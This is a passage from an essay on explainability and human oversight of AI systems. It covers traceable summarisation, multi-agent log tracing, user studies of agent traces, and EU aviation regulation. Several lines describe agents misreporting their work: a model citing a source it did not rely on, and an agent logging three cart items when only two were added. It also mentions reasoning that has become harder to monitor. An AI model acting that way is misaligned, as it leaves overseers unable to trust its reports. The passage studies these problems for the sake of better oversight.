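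In Carvell and colleagues' assessment, instructors watch an agent control traffic in three half-hour simulations and grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. This tests competence without requiring an explanation, but the supervising controller still has to judge each recommendation during a shift. The project's work on assuring its simulator doesn't address this either, because Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) leave explainability out of their analysis in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*.

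### Building the steps into the system

Designers can instead make a system decide through steps that people can read, as Agent Mallard does with its rules and simulations. Such a system can still include a learned part. In the constructed district, a network could estimate only the separation distance from recent position errors, and the formula would then calculate the limit from that distance. The operator would see both the distance of 100 m and the resulting limit of 21. The network's estimate would still be opaque, but the operator could compare it with the position errors.

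This arrangement can discard information because it forces every decision through familiar quantities. The formula, for example, assumes that drones are spread evenly, while a network that went straight from positions to a limit might have learned to allow for crowding.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an early example with language models, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books too long for it to read at once. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Someone who doubted a sentence in the final summary could trace it back through the lower-level summaries to the original passage. People could also judge a single step without reading the whole book.

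The tree of summaries is a real derivation, because the model wrote each summary from the texts below it. The model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book, so a complete view would have to link to those as well. Each summary is still a network's output and could contain invented details. The method can also lose a detail that seems trivial in chapter 2 but matters in chapter 30, because the model summarises chapter 2 without access to the later chapters. Tracing the final summary downwards would not reveal the omission, since nothing in the summary would point to it. Most of the summaries were also clearly worse than those people wrote.

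Later work tested whether separate steps make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split a question into simpler ones and answer each without seeing the rest. By their measures, the model's reasoning was more faithful than when it reasoned in one continuous text, but its answers were somewhat less accurate. Separation helps because, when answering one part, the model can't use a hint that appears only in another.

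### Following an agent's answer to its sources

Developers now often let the models themselves divide up the work. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running code, and reads the result before choosing the next. In some systems, a lead agent makes a plan, divides the job among other agents and combines their results. The lead agent creates this hierarchy during the job and may change it partway through, so the operator does not have a ready-made hierarchy to inspect, as with the tree of book summaries.

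In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied a team of five agents that was asked how many at bats (official turns at batting) the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season had that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages, which filled 6,368 words of log, but did not give the correct answer, 519.

People who read the log found several causes. The web-browsing agent misread the table of statistics. The lead agent's instructions were too general and left out steps such as sorting the table. The agents also tended to fall back on a famous player from that team. To find these errors without reading the whole log, a person would need a view that links four things.

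| Item | In the baseball question | What the link should record | Error it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final claim | The number of at bats | The subtask results behind the number | A number for the wrong player |
| Subtask result | The player with the most walks | The lead agent's instruction and the tool outputs the result rests on | A famous name that did not come from the table |
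| Tool output | The table as the agent received it | The action that produced it, and when | An unsorted or incomplete table |
| Source | The web page | Its address, date and relevant passage | Statistics for another season |

These are mostly computed-from relations. A chronological log contains the items but often not the links between them, because a message may depend on one from 40 messages earlier rather than the one just before it. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs these links from logs and shows dependency patterns that aren't visible in the raw logs. The work is preliminary, and there is no benchmark of correct links to check the reconstruction against. Where possible, a system should record the links as it works, so that nobody has to infer them later.

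Missing links are also informative. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, proposes asking which recorded relation is missing when an error occurs. It treats an agent's unsupported claim as a distinct type of failure that researchers can measure. The famous player would be an example if no tool output led to his name. The survey also notes that a bad input to a tool spreads through later actions, and that records must survive when agents store something in memory and retrieve it in a later session.

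Even a complete set of links doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a link from the claim to a web page shows only that the agent had the page, not that it relied on it. A language model may have learned a player's statistics during training, produced the number from memory and cited the page anyway. A person can test for this with Epperson and colleagues' tool, AGDebugger, by returning the agents to an earlier point, editing a message and running them again. If the person changes the number in the table and the final answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't come from the table. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one rerun isn't enough.

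Operators could also inspect the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) that GPT‑6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### What people find in the traces

An agent's trace is the record of its plans, actions and comments that the user can see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each study.

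In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the participant and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two. A view that linked the log entry to the cart would have given the participant a chance to notice the discrepancy.

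The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification, fewer with citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process; the sensible high-level plan had reassured them despite mistakes in its execution. But they also felt lost when a summary showed too little of the process.

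For the last study, the researchers built an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are rough because the study had 12 participants, but it is worrying that confidence in missed errors rose while accuracy did not. The Delft experiment on air traffic advice also found that showing people more of the basis for the advice did not reliably improve their decisions, although the links did help them identify the fault.

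Epperson and colleagues' participants had more technical experience, and they too found the work slow. Six people had 15 minutes to diagnose each failed run. With AGDebugger, they read for about ten of those minutes before trying a change. They described the errors equally well with the full tool and with a version that lacked the overview and the ability to reset and edit, although five of the six preferred the full tool. Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, and the other six did not work out how to correct the errors even though they had been told what went wrong at a lower level.

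Layered summaries may help people read a system's logs. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) arranges a multi-agent system's behaviour in three layers: the overall plan and its progress, the actions within it, and the logs of single operations. Twelve developers identified more potential errors with the layers than with the operation logs alone, and reported less mental demand. Moving through these layers is close to a downward transition through levels, and the result is the most encouraging of the three studies.

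However, DiLLS reconstructs its upper layers by questioning the system in natural language, so a summary could describe a tidy plan that the agents never followed. Developers can catch this by opening the operation logs, but the summaries are meant to make that rarely necessary. Researchers could plant false statements in some summaries and count how many people check them against the logs.

Outside such studies, people may check even less carefully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they mostly spot-checked agents' work and relied on rules of thumb. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. An operator who also has to watch traffic would have less time for checking than any of these developers or engineers.

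### What regulators ask for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, on transparency, requires organisations using a system the Act classes as high-risk to be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the people overseeing such a system to be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires a system to reveal its inner steps, and Article 13 requires details of a system's ability to explain its output only where applicable.

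These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Articles 13 and 14 affect civil aviation only indirectly. The act amended the EU's main aviation safety regulation to require lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. A company selling a traffic-management system would therefore follow those aviation rules, not the two articles.

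More specific guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as summarised by Mehmeti and colleagues, distinguishes explanations for developers, for people using the system in operation, and for those who maintain and govern it afterwards. This fits the views of the TAPAS staff, who had little use for the most detailed explanations during operation but thought that training and certification would need them. According to the Bluebird case study, EASA also expects more explainability when AI works jointly with people than when it only assists them.

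In its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA also asks developers to choose a level of abstraction that suits the task and the user's expertise, to let users request more detail, and to ensure that the explanations are valid. The first two support downward transitions. The third should rule out explanations that are merely plausible, but validity is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. For a system like the TAPAS flow planner, the developer should have to show both that the tree agrees with the network at a high rate and that changing the reported cause changes the decision.

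The AI Act does not apply in the UK, which has its own aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. According to the Bluebird case study, the UK has no established route for approving a reinforcement-learning agent for live airspace, and the authority's guidance on AI is still incomplete.
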